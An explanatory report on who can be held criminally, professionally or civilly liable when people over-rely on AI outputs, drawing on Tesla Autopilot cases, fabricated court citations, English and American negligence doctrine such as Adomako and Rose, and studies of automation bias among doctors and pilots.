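# Criminal and professional blame for people who over-rely on AI in high-stakes decisions

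## What over-reliance on AI is, and who can punish it

Over-reliance on AI means accepting or acting on an AI system's output without the checking the situation calls for. In the 1990s, long before ChatGPT's release in 2022, psychologists and engineers were studying people who trusted automatic equipment too much. The problem has since spread to cars, courtrooms, hospitals and financial advice, where one wrong output can lead to someone's death or the loss of their savings. The person who trusted the machine is usually the first to be held responsible. Who can punish them, and how severely, depends on the setting and on how careless they were.

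In April 2019, a man driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car had Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates but requires the driver to supervise it at all times. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour without braking, and the crash killed a 22-year-old woman and severely injured her boyfriend (Insurance Journal, 2026). After such a crash, a prosecutor can charge the driver, a road-safety agency can investigate the car, and the victims or their families can sue the driver, the manufacturer or both.

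Citing an invented case in a court document does less visible damage. In the High Court case *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a trainee barrister in London cited five non-existent decisions on behalf of a homeless man in a claim against his local council. The council's lawyers spent time searching for the cases, and the court risked deciding a housing claim on made-up law. Judges, the regulators of barristers and solicitors and, in theory, the police could all respond. The barrister denied using AI for research, though she later said she might have used AI-written search summaries without realising it. The judge who first dealt with the matter could not tell whether she had used AI, but found her conduct improper because she had cited the cases without caring whether they existed.

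The other two settings need invented examples. Suppose a hospital's AI system marks a scan as normal, the radiologist signs it off after a glance, and the patient's tumour grows for another year. The medical licensing body could discipline the radiologist, the patient could sue, and if the patient died, a prosecutor might consider a manslaughter charge. Now suppose a financial adviser passes on an AI system's recommendation to put a retired client's savings into a volatile fund, without checking whether it suits the client's needs, and the client loses the money. The client can claim it back from the adviser or the firm, and the financial regulator can fine the adviser or ban them from the business.

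### Over-reliance, misuse and bad luck

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat over-reliance as something people do, as opposed to something they feel. A radiologist may trust the software completely and still read every scan, while a sceptical colleague in a hurry signs off without looking. Only the colleague over-relies. The same paper describes over-reliance as typically unintentional, and this is what separates it from deliberate misuse. Someone who asks a chatbot to help plan a fraud is an ordinary criminal with a new tool. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for legal practitioners, concludes that the AI's help leaves the analysis of that user's guilt essentially unchanged. Someone who over-relies wants the right answer and assumes they have it. (The vocabulary can mislead here: a typology that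 Parasuraman and Riley published in 1997, and that researchers still cite, uses the word "misuse" for over-reliance.)

It is harder to separate over-reliance from reasonable reliance that turns out badly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure these things, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. These definitions work in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the right answer, but the first seems much too harsh as a test of blame. A radiologist who studied the scan carefully, saw nothing and agreed with the software would be blamed just because a tumour turned up later. Blame should depend on whether the person checked as much as they should have, given what they could know at the time.

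How much checking is enough varies a lot. The answer is easy for lawyers, because looking up a case takes little effort, but harder for doctors. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, gives the example of an AI system that diagnoses a tumour and recommends chemotherapy. There is evidence that AI beats humans at some diagnostic tests, so a doctor who wrongly overrules the system could be in breach of duty. The paper also describes a case in which undetected bias in the training data leads to harm even though everyone involved acted reasonably. There may be nobody to blame for that harm.

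Over-reliance seems to contribute regularly to AI failures. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models review 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They counted a case only when all three models agreed that people had relied on an AI system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. The number of such cases per year rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread. Better reporting could explain some of the rise, so it is weak evidence that individual users have become more careless.

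### Four routes of blame

A public prosecutor brings a criminal case, usually after a police investigation, and must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. In the Law Commission's example of causing death by careless driving, the prosecutor must prove both that the driving was careless and that it caused the death. Penalties range from fines and driving bans to prison, and are meant to punish blameworthy conduct and deter others from it. Society mostly reserves criminal punishment for deliberate wrongdoing, according to Just Security, so a prosecution for over-reliance is an exception. Police sometimes name the trust itself as part of the offence. In 2024, officers in Washington State arrested a Tesla driver after a crash that killed a motorcyclist. The affidavit, quoted by Fortune (2024), mentioned his phone and his "putting trust in the machine to drive for him". Prosecutors had filed no charges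 by 31 July 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024).

Courts also police their own proceedings, and a lawyer who submits a fabricated citation (a reference to a decision that does not exist) tends to get into trouble there first. In England, a judge can start proceedings for contempt of court on their own initiative, and so can a government law officer or anyone with a sufficient interest, such as the other side in the case. Contempt carries up to two years in prison and needs proof to the criminal standard. According to the High Court, the person must know that the material is false or lack an honest belief that it is true, so carelessness is not enough. As a lesser sanction, a judge can order a lawyer to pay the costs that the other side wasted if the lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, which needs proof only to the ordinary civil standard. Judges can also throw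 out the case or criticise the lawyer publicly, though the High Court thought that criticism alone would rarely be a sufficient response to fake material. These powers are meant to protect the administration of justice, which depends on judges being able to believe what lawyers tell them.

Professional discipline starts with a complaint from a client, a colleague or a judge, or with the licensing body's own inquiry. English tribunals for lawyers and doctors decide whether misconduct is more likely than not, while many American states require "clear and convincing" evidence to discipline a lawyer, a standard between the civil and criminal ones. The outcome can be a reprimand, a fine, conditions on practice, suspension or removal from the profession. Licensing bodies exist to protect the public and maintain confidence in the profession, so honest error is a weaker excuse than one might expect.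 The Bar Council, which represents barristers, warns in guidance quoted by the High Court that misleading a court by accident would still count as incompetent and grossly negligent. Discipline applies only to people with a professional licence, so it can't be used against a private motorist.

The injured person or their family brings a civil claim. In a negligence claim they must show, on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the harm. The purpose is compensation, usually in money, although American juries can add punitive damages. Unlike criminal courts, civil courts in many places can divide responsibility by percentage among several parties, a rule known as comparative fault. In the Key Largo crash case, for example, a jury in August 2025 found that Autopilot was defective, because the car had failed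 to recognise a parked vehicle and brake, and that the driver was negligent, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. The verdict against Tesla was $243 million, and a judge upheld it in February 2026. In July the Washington Legal Foundation asked the appeal court to reverse the $200 million punitive part, arguing among other things that the jury had held the driver primarily responsible (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026).

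One event can lead to several of these at once. In *Ayinde*, the judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each and required referrals to two regulators. The court considered contempt at a later hearing but did not start proceedings, the New Law Journal reported. The Law Commission says a lawyer in this position may also face a professional negligence claim.

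On 19 June 2026, a Tesla ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. Within two weeks, prosecutors had charged the driver with manslaughter, the federal road-safety regulator was investigating, and the woman's family had sued Tesla for gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). These were still allegations in early July 2026, and it is unclear whether the driver over-relied on the car's software. He told police that the car was in Full Self-Driving mode (another Tesla driver-assistance system), but Tesla says he overrode it by flooring the accelerator. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) also reports that documents describe an override seconds before the crash.

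### Degrees of fault

Most of these bodies care about what was going on in the person's head. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many US states have drawn on, defines several degrees of fault, and lawyers elsewhere use similar ones. Suppose a woman is using a driver-assistance system and her car hits a pedestrian. From worst to mildest:

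- Intention: she wants the car to hit him, and lets it.
- Knowledge: she has no wish to hurt him, but she is practically certain that the car will not stop and does nothing.
- Recklessness: she knows that the system sometimes misses pedestrians at night, and she watches a film anyway.
- Gross negligence: the danger never crosses her mind, but she has climbed into the back seat for a nap, which is careless enough to deserve criminal punishment.
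- Negligence: she looks down at a message for a few seconds longer than a reasonable driver would.
- Strict liability: she watches the road throughout, but the car was over the speed limit, and the speeding offence requires no fault at all.

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person is criminally negligent only if their failure to notice a risk is a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. The Code's definition is therefore closer to gross negligence in the list above than to the ordinary negligence that is enough for a civil claim.

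People who over-rely on AI rarely have the most culpable states of mind, because they believed the output. The Code makes a mistake of fact a defence when it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires, so sincere trust in a machine can defeat a charge that depends on intention or knowledge. It is much less help against a charge of negligence, because the trust itself may have been careless. Recklessness falls in between and can be difficult to prove. The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system write to investors with no human checking, and the system learns that false statements sell better. Nobody at the company knows about any particular falsehood, so prosecutors would have to show that the company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. The Commission thinks this may be hard to prove, and without that proof nobody would be criminally liable.

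### Why the blame has to land on a person or a company

Nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system because, as the Law Commission explains, it has no legal personality. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, adds that criminal law assumes an actor with self-reflection and free will, and that punishing a machine would not serve the purposes of punishment. Corporations complicate this argument, since many countries convict them even though they cannot be imprisoned either. But a corporation has money to lose and managers who want to keep it. A legislature could grant AI systems legal personality, as India has done for temples and New Zealand for a river. The Law Commission records the objection that developers could then use their own systems as "liability shields".

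That leaves the user, who acts on the output; the deployer, which is the firm or hospital that puts the system to use; and the developer, which makes it. In the missed tumour example, they are the radiologist, the hospital and the software company. A motorist in her own car has no deployer between her and the manufacturer. Real supply chains are often longer. In the Law Commission's medical example, one company trains a general model, another adapts it for diagnosis, and others prepare the data and write the surrounding software before a doctor sees any of it. Sachoulidou discusses this as the "problem of many hands", where having so many contributors can make it very difficult to find the critical mistake. Control is also split, since the hospital can stop using the system but may have had little say in its design.

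The user, by contrast, is easy to identify. When an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver but saw no basis for charging the company, as Just Security recounts. Developers know that users trust their products too much. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, quotes Microsoft's documentation for its Copilot assistant, which gives a doctor accepting an incorrect output as an example of over-reliance. If users keep taking the blame for these errors, developers may have less reason to make failures rarer or easier to spot. Fear of punishment might also make users choose products more carefully, which would push developers towards safety.

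## When careless trust in a machine becomes a crime

Most countries had not adapted their criminal law to AI by 2024, as Sachoulidou noted in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*. A prosecutor who wants to charge someone for trusting a machine therefore has to use an ordinary offence, usually some form of manslaughter or negligent homicide if somebody has died. The prosecutor must then prove, roughly, that the user owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, that the user's state of mind or degree of carelessness was bad enough, and that the breach caused the death.

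An invented case helps show how the tests differ. One night, a hospital's AI system for suggesting drug doses suggests ten times the right dose of morphine for a child. The doctor accepts it and the child dies. In one version the doctor is Dr Ahmed, who read a notice last week that the system sometimes misplaces the decimal point in doses for small children. In the other it is Dr Brown, who started work yesterday. Nobody has told her that the system makes mistakes, and her colleagues have praised it.

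Duty is rarely in dispute, since doctors owe one to their patients and drivers owe one to everybody else on the road. Whether a duty exists matters more when someone's only fault is failing to act. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a failure to act is a crime only if a statute makes it one or the person had a legal duty to act. A man who keeps quiet after seeing a chatbot give his neighbour dangerous advice about her heart pills would normally commit no crime. Both doctors probably breached their duty, because it takes a few seconds to read a dose and notice that it is far too high.

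### The American tests

The Code defines both recklessness and negligence in terms of a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". A reckless person consciously disregards the risk, and doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in that situation. A negligent person should have been aware of the risk, and failing to notice it is a gross deviation from reasonable care. Whether a risk is unjustifiable can depend partly on the benefits of AI. If the dosing system makes far fewer mistakes than tired doctors, using it may be a reasonable risk, though that hardly justifies ignoring a known fault.

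Dr Ahmed looks reckless, because she knew about the decimal point and went ahead. But the prosecutor has to show that she consciously disregarded the risk when she accepted the dose. If she had forgotten the notice, a negligence charge is more likely to succeed. Dr Brown was not reckless, because she was unaware of any risk. But missing a tenfold overdose may well have been a gross deviation from the care a reasonable doctor would take, which would make her negligent.

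The difference matters because the Code requires at least recklessness when a statute doesn't specify a state of mind. Dr Brown can therefore be guilty only of offences that expressly cover negligence, such as negligent homicide. New Jersey copied the Code's definition of negligence and added that the civil standard doesn't apply, as Justia's *2020 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2020) shows. There are "difficulties and potential injustice" in punishing people for what they should have been aware of, according to Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students. Requiring something worse than civil negligence is meant to reduce that injustice.

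### The English test

The leading English case is *R v Adomako*, decided by the House of Lords in 1994, in which an anaesthetist failed to notice that a patient's breathing tube had become disconnected. To convict someone of gross negligence manslaughter, the jury must be sure that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the death, and that the breach was bad enough to be a crime. The last requirement is close to circular, since jurors convict if they think the conduct deserves a conviction.

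English prosecutors don't need to prove that the defendant noticed the danger. It is enough that the risk would have been obvious to a reasonable person in the defendant's position, according to a Crown Prosecution Service document published by the Gosport Independent Panel, an inquiry into deaths at an English hospital. The risk must be of death, not just serious injury.

So Dr Brown's sincere trust in the system protects her less than one might expect. Any doctor should know that ten times the right dose of morphine can kill a child, and the number was on the screen in front of her. A jury would be more likely to call Dr Ahmed's breach gross, because she had received the notice about decimal points. If the dose had instead been 30% too high because the system had misread a blood test, a manslaughter charge against either doctor would be much weaker. The notice would not have helped Dr Ahmed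 spot this error, and Dr Brown would have had no obvious reason to suspect it.

### *Rose* and the check that nobody made

Many people who over-rely on AI never look at the evidence that would have revealed the error. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Honey Maria Rose v R* (2017) bears directly on them, although the case did not involve AI. In February 2012, seven-year-old Vincent Barker had a routine eye test at a Boots shop in Ipswich. An assistant photographed the backs of his eyes, and the photographs showed swelling of the optic nerve. An eye specialist later said that any competent optometrist would have referred him urgently to hospital. Rose, the optometrist, recorded no concerns and set his next appointment for a year later. He died in July from a build-up of fluid on the brain, which surgeons could have treated at any point until the day he fell ill.

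Rose seems to have looked at different images by mistake, perhaps another patient's, according to At Work Partnership's *Legal News*. The shop's software did not record when anyone opened an image, so it could not show which images she had seen. (Prosecutors would have the same problem with an AI system that doesn't log whether the user opened the scan behind a result.) A jury convicted her of manslaughter, and she received a suspended two-year prison sentence. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in July 2017. It later refused to let the prosecution take the case to the Supreme Court, according to AOP's *Acquittal stands for Honey Rose* (2017).

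In the passages quoted in *Rose v Regina*, the judges held that a serious and obvious risk of death must be reasonably foreseeable from what the defendant knew at the moment of the breach, not from what she would have known if she had done her job properly. "A mere possibility that an assessment might reveal something life-threatening" is not enough. Vincent had come for a routine check, and his few headaches over Christmas had gone. In a passage quoted by Stern (2017), the barrister who represented Rose, the judges warned that under a different ruling, professionals would commit manslaughter by negligently leaving out routine eye or blood tests that would have revealed a fatal condition.

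The same reasoning seems to protect many people who never check AI outputs. For example, a radiologist might sign off two hundred routine scans without opening any of them because the software has marked them normal. One of them shows a treatable condition that later kills the patient. When she signed, she knew that the patient had no symptoms and that a usually reliable system had found nothing. A reasonable radiologist who knew this would foresee a small chance that one of the scans showed something deadly. She has clearly breached her duty, but an English court would probably not call that small chance an obvious risk of death. The software's wrong answer might even help her defence, because it gave her another reason to think the patient was safe.

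The Court of Appeal later held in *Mohammed Abdul Kuddus v The Queen* (2019) that foreseeing "only a chance that the risk of death might arise" does not justify a conviction. A 15-year-old girl had ordered a takeaway online, and her friend had typed "nuts, prawns" in the comments box. The restaurant's manager saw the note, but the owner, who was cooking, did not. The girl died after an allergic reaction, and a jury convicted both men of manslaughter. The judges quashed the owner's conviction because he knew nothing of her allergy. A hospital manager who installs an AI system without arranging for anyone to check it could make a similar argument about a patient she has never heard of.

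Oddly, an optometrist who opens the right photograph, sees the swelling and carelessly lets it pass can therefore be in more trouble than one who never opens it. Mullock (2018), in *Gross Negligence (Medical) Manslaughter and the Puzzling Implications of Negligent Ignorance*, argues that *Rose* subtly modified the *Adomako* test. *Rose* is still good law. The High Court relied on it in January 2025 in a case about a coroner's inquest, described in Parklane Plowden's *Clarifying a conclusion of unlawful killing*. A risk still counts as obvious only if it is glaring at the time, without further investigation.

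*Rose* doesn't protect everyone who fails to look. In *Winterton v R* (2018), a trench collapsed on a building site and killed a labourer. It was about two metres deep, in loose ground, with vertical, unsupported sides. The site manager said he had never seen it in a dangerous state, and his lawyers argued that under *Rose* he could be guilty only if he had. But he had visited the site daily during the week the trench was dug. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction because the danger was there for him to see and the jury could have concluded that he knew about it or was wilfully blind. The judges compared him to the anaesthetist in *Adomako*.

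The question for an AI user is therefore whether the danger was already visible or would have shown up only after a further check. The tenfold dose on Dr Brown's screen is like the trench, and so is the road ahead of a driver who is looking at a phone. The unopened scan is more like Vincent's photographs. American law might treat the radiologist more harshly, because the Code has no explicit rule like the one in *Rose*. But under the Code, too, jurors must judge her failure to notice the risk in light of "the circumstances known to" her.

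Jurors may find this distinction hard to keep in mind once they know somebody has died. Henderson Chambers' *R v Hawkins Dixon and MPM North West Limited* (2021) describes a prosecution in which the Crown said that the risk of death was obvious when a person falls 30 metres off a pier. The judge agreed with the defence that this was the wrong question. Similarly, a fatal dose is always dangerous once the patient has received it, but the jury has to ask how things looked when the doctor accepted it.

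The takeaway owner escaped a manslaughter conviction but had pleaded guilty to health-and-safety and food-safety offences, for which the sentences were five and three months in prison. The Court of Appeal added that owners cannot avoid their responsibilities by making sure they never see the orders, and that failing to set up protective systems could justify a manslaughter conviction in an appropriate case.

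### Which warnings count

A warning can hurt a user's defence in two ways. It is evidence that the user knew of the risk, which a prosecutor must prove to establish recklessness. It can also add to what a reasonable person in the user's position would have known, which matters for negligence even if the user paid no attention to the warning.

The strongest warnings are specific and repeated. Just Security discusses *People v. Knoller*, a 2007 California case about a woman whose two dogs killed a neighbour. People had told her that the dogs were dangerous and needed muzzles, the dogs had threatened people or other animals or been out of control about thirty times, and she admitted that she was too weak to hold them. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and California's Supreme Court held that this charge required awareness that she was endangering someone's life. The equivalent AI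 user would be a doctor who had caught the AI making the same decimal error several times and then stopped checking.

Training can provide similar evidence. The takeaway's manager had filled in parts of a food-safety pack, and he admitted in court that he knew allergies could be fatal. Publicity can too, though more slowly. Local officials had written to every catering business in Lancashire about allergens in 2014, and by 2019 the judges thought awareness was widespread enough that courts would "rigorously scrutinise" restaurants. Awareness of chatbots' errors is probably spreading in a similar way. A lawyer in 2026 will struggle to persuade anyone that she had never heard of fabricated citations, although contempt of court still depends on what she actually knew or believed.

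A warning also has to reach the right person. The day before the trench collapsed, a visitor from the water company told the men working there that it was unsafe, but he didn't think the site manager was present. In the takeaway case, the note reached the manager but not the cook. If a developer emails a list of known faults to a hospital's IT department, the email is weak evidence of what Dr Brown knew, though it may be good evidence of what the hospital knew.

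None of these cases involved the kind of warning that AI users see most often, a line such as "AI can make mistakes" above a button they must click. Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, explain why knowing of such a general risk is weak evidence of guilt. They distinguish between foreseeing that a particular family might die, that one might hit a pedestrian, and that something might go wrong. A general warning proves only that the user foresaw the last of these. Everyone who uses a machine knows it can fail, and if accepting that chance were enough for guilt, users would be close to strictly liable for every malfunction.

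Clicking through a routine warning should count for very little as proof of recklessness, which requires the user to consciously disregard a risk. A click in March is poor evidence of what the user was thinking in October. It should count for a little more in a negligence case, because otherwise professionals could protect themselves by refusing to read warnings. How much more should depend on what the warning says and when it appears. "Check the decimal point for children under five", displayed next to the dose, is a serious warning. But a user who has dismissed it five hundred times without incident may no longer take it in, and a jury should hear that too.

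The rules also give people a reason to stay ignorant. Giannini and Kwik quote the legal scholar Rebecca Williams, who told the House of Lords that users and others have "a great incentive" to avoid finding out what a machine-learning system is doing, since knowing less makes liability easier to deny. *Rose* arguably strengthens that incentive. The main limit on it is the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which deliberately avoiding the facts can be as culpable as knowing them. But the doctrine doesn't cover people who sincerely trust the machine. Under the *Model Penal Code*, awareness of a high probability that something is true counts as knowledge, unless the person actually believes that it is false. A doctor who suspects that a dose is wrong and chooses not to check therefore risks conviction, while one who is sure that it is right can't be convicted of *knowing* otherwise, although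 she may still be negligent.

### When the machine's error comes in between

In cases of over-reliance, a machine's mistake usually comes between the user's lapse and the harm. Blaming the machine for a death rarely works as a defence on its own, because a death can have several causes. The jury in the trench case had to decide whether the manager's breach "caused or significantly contributed to" the death, wording that allows a careless user and a defective product to be causes of the same death.

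The argument is even weaker for someone whose job was to supervise the machine. If Dr Brown was there to catch wrong doses, she can hardly claim that a wrong dose was unforeseeable. In *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, Sachoulidou argues that a system's unpredictability can weaken or remove the causal link between a human and the harm. She thinks it can also rule out negligence, because nobody could foresee the harm, but she accepts an exception to this second point for people with a legal duty to monitor the system and step in. Even for them, causation should require an error of roughly the kind that the supervision was meant to prevent. If the software had sent the morphine to a different patient's pump while Dr Brown was failing to read the dose, her lapse would have had little to do with the death.

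Proving that a proper check would have saved the victim is often harder. In *R v Broughton*, as described by the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2020), an expert said that timely medical help would have given a young woman a 90% chance of survival. The court held that this left a realistic possibility that she would have died anyway. A 90% chance easily meets the civil standard of more likely than not, but it was too low for a jury to be sure.

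The uncertainties multiply when someone fails to catch an AI's error. Suppose a careful radiologist would have had an 80% chance of spotting the tumour the software missed, and early treatment would then have had a 90% chance of saving the patient. The chance that a proper check would have saved her is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Her family could win a civil claim on those numbers, but a manslaughter prosecution should fail. Causation is much easier to prove in the morphine case, because refusing the dose would have prevented the overdose.

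Causation can also be hard to prove when the user had too little time to react. If a system fails half a second before a collision, even an attentive supervisor could not have reacted, so the inattention made no difference. Giannini and Kwik add that passive monitoring dulls people's attention, so they may need several seconds to understand what is happening after a machine hands back control. Whether this should also excuse the user's inattention is a separate question. English judges leave much of the decision about causation to jurors. In a careless-driving case quoted in *Causation in homicide* (2024), Lord Justice Toulson said that the jury must decide whether the defendant should "fairly be regarded" as having brought about the death.

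### Does AI defeat the law of negligence?

Giannini and Kwik use the term "negligence failures" for cases in which AI causes harm but it is hard to identify anyone liable under the usual elements of negligence (risk-taking, foreseeability and awareness). They write mainly about automated vehicles. An owner may have no way of foreseeing that a reflection off a rooftop will cause the car to make an error, and even the car's designers may be unable to explain the error afterwards. The owner may be aware of a general risk but not of this one, and may have no real control over the car when the error occurs. Prosecutors who look further up the supply chain face the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to the harm that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

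Sachoulidou's *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* notes that few laws or technical standards yet specify how much care each person owes when designing, monitoring or using an AI system. More standards should come from the EU's AI Act, but private companies help write them, and she worries that these companies may care more about keeping costs down than about safety. Panattoni (2025), in *Generative AI and criminal law*, likewise finds no established standard of due care for generative AI, and gives health workers' over-reliance on its outputs as an example of how it can lead to unintended harm. Without a standard, a doctor who checks one output in ten can't know in advance whether that is enough to avoid criminal liability.

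Courts have long dealt with defective tools. Someone who drives with bad brakes doesn't need to understand hydraulics to know that people may get hurt. Giannini and Kwik think AI complicates the comparison slightly, because bad brakes have a limited and predictable range of consequences, while the possible effects of a failing AI system are "theoretically limitless".

For most users, this contrast seems overstated. A dosing system fails by suggesting a wrong dose, and a scan reader fails by missing an abnormality or reporting one that isn't there. The user doesn't have to foresee why the error happens. The anaesthetist in *Adomako* was responsible for noticing that a tube had come loose, whatever had loosened it. A lack of standards is also a familiar problem. Juries, with help from expert witnesses, have long judged new practices by asking what a reasonable professional would have done.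 So existing law can handle users who had a workable way of checking and didn't use it.

The reply is less convincing when the user has no way to check the system's output. An AI system might find signs of disease that no doctor can see, so looking at the scan again would prove nothing. The doctor can then only decide whether to rely on the system at all, and the hospital has often made that decision already. If everyone took reasonable care, nobody committed a crime under ordinary negligence law. In *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, Sachoulidou would rather admit this gap in liability than stretch causation to blame the nearest human. Giannini and Kwik object for similar reasons to giving drivers a duty to take back control and then blaming them for everything that happens afterwards, whether or not they had time to react.

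## Why people accept wrong answers from automated systems

A jury decides whether someone was negligent by comparing them with a reasonable person, so it helps to know how people respond when a machine gives them a wrong answer. Psychologists call the main problem automation bias, the tendency to give an automated system's output too much weight and to look less for contrary evidence. In *Automation Bias*, an early study of pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut).

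*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) follows Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) in describing automation bias as users treating automated suggestions as infallible and no longer looking for other information. It measures the bias as Goddard and colleagues (2012) proposed in their review of medical systems, by counting the cases in which someone gave up a right answer after seeing a wrong output.

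### How a wrong answer gets through

Dr Brown, the new doctor who accepted a tenfold overdose of morphine, would probably have gone wrong in stages. The dosing system took over a calculation that used to need her attention, so she turned to the parents' questions and the next patient. She then used the output as a shortcut, accepting the dose on the screen because those doses were usually right, instead of working out the dose for a child of that weight. Finally, she missed the evidence that the dose was wrong. The child's weight was on the chart, and the nurse had to open several ampoules instead of one. She might have noticed both if she had been doing the calculation herself.

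Dr Brown made an error of commission, because she followed wrong advice. In an error of omission, the user misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a radiologist might overlook a suspicious spot on a scan because the software that usually circles such spots did not circle that one.

Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment that produced both kinds of error. Eighty students flew simulated flights, following a moving target with a joystick while monitoring gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. For six other events, the aid made a recommendation that the gauges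 or map contradicted. Students followed these recommendations 3.92 times on average, and only one student never followed any.

These students did not have an inflated opinion of the aid. It was right 94% of the time, and they guessed about 82%. So people can doubt a machine, know that there is a better source on the same screen, and still do what the machine recommends. This makes a user's general awareness that AI can be wrong even weaker evidence of recklessness than it first appears. (The aid was still worth having. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others.)

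A user who makes an error of commission may never have looked at the contrary evidence, or may have looked at it and decided that the machine was more likely to be right. Skitka designed further studies to distinguish the two. The difference could matter a lot in court. If Dr Brown read the child's weight, thought the dose looked odd and deferred to the system anyway, a prosecutor has some evidence of recklessness. If she never looked at the weight, the prosecutor probably has to rely on negligence.

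### Wrong advice in front of doctors

A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations to which the researchers had added errors in three cases. Consulting the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

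The doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and the second in 76.1%. These averages cover all six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If those three account for the whole gap, the wrong advice lowered scores on them by an average of about 28 points.

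The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that suggests it is. Incorrect recommendations made the participants significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

Radiologists did even worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven of them rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

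Rosbach and colleagues found a much smaller effect among 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a real AI system that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. A common DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that line. In 560 estimates with AI, the experts switched to the AI's side of the line 67 times. They corrected a mistake of their own in 29 of these cases and gave up a correct answer in the other 38, about 7% of all estimates. Goddard and colleagues had reported rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields.

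The 7% figure is 38 reversals out of 560 estimates, but those estimates include many in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong to begin with. The rate must be higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. However, some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the software, because people who judge the same image twice often give different answers, and no group repeated the task without AI.

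The experts seldom just copied the AI's number. Rosbach and colleagues modelled the final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's estimate

A weight of 0 means ignoring the AI and a weight of 1 means copying it. The experts' average was about 0.5. Suppose a pathologist correctly estimates that a sample is 20% tumour cells, and the AI's figure is 40%. Giving each figure equal weight produces 30%, which is above the laboratory's minimum for DNA testing. The laboratory then tests a sample with too little tumour DNA, and the result may be a false negative. The patient could be harmed, but averaging the two figures is hardly reckless. According to the same paper, it is generally rational to give half the weight to well-meant, independent advice. A court that saw only the final figure might wrongly conclude that the pathologist had trusted the AI blindly.

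### Expertise, time pressure and explanations

Experience helps only partly. In the mammography experiment, even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. In the pathology study, experts with over 15 years' experience gave the AI's figure roughly 0.18 less weight, on the scale from 0 to 1, than those with under five years. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on teaching decisions. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%.

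A person's confidence in an answer is a poor guide to whether they checked it. The pathology experts felt surer of their answers when they had the AI, and the surer they felt, the more they relied on it. So a doctor may sincerely testify that she was certain of a diagnosis even though much of her certainty came from the software.

The effect of time pressure is less clear. Rosbach and colleagues gave the experts ten seconds per image in half of the trials. The experts gave up a correct answer 19 times in 280 both with and without the countdown. When they did, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. With so few cases this difference could be chance, although across all trials reliance on the AI was also higher with the countdown, at 0.54 compared with 0.48. Earlier studies had mixed results on whether hurried people rely more on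 automation. Gitau (2026) argues in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that automation bias is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is hard and the system seems authoritative, and that doctors who examine blood and bone marrow samples face all three. The hospital usually decides how much time a doctor has.

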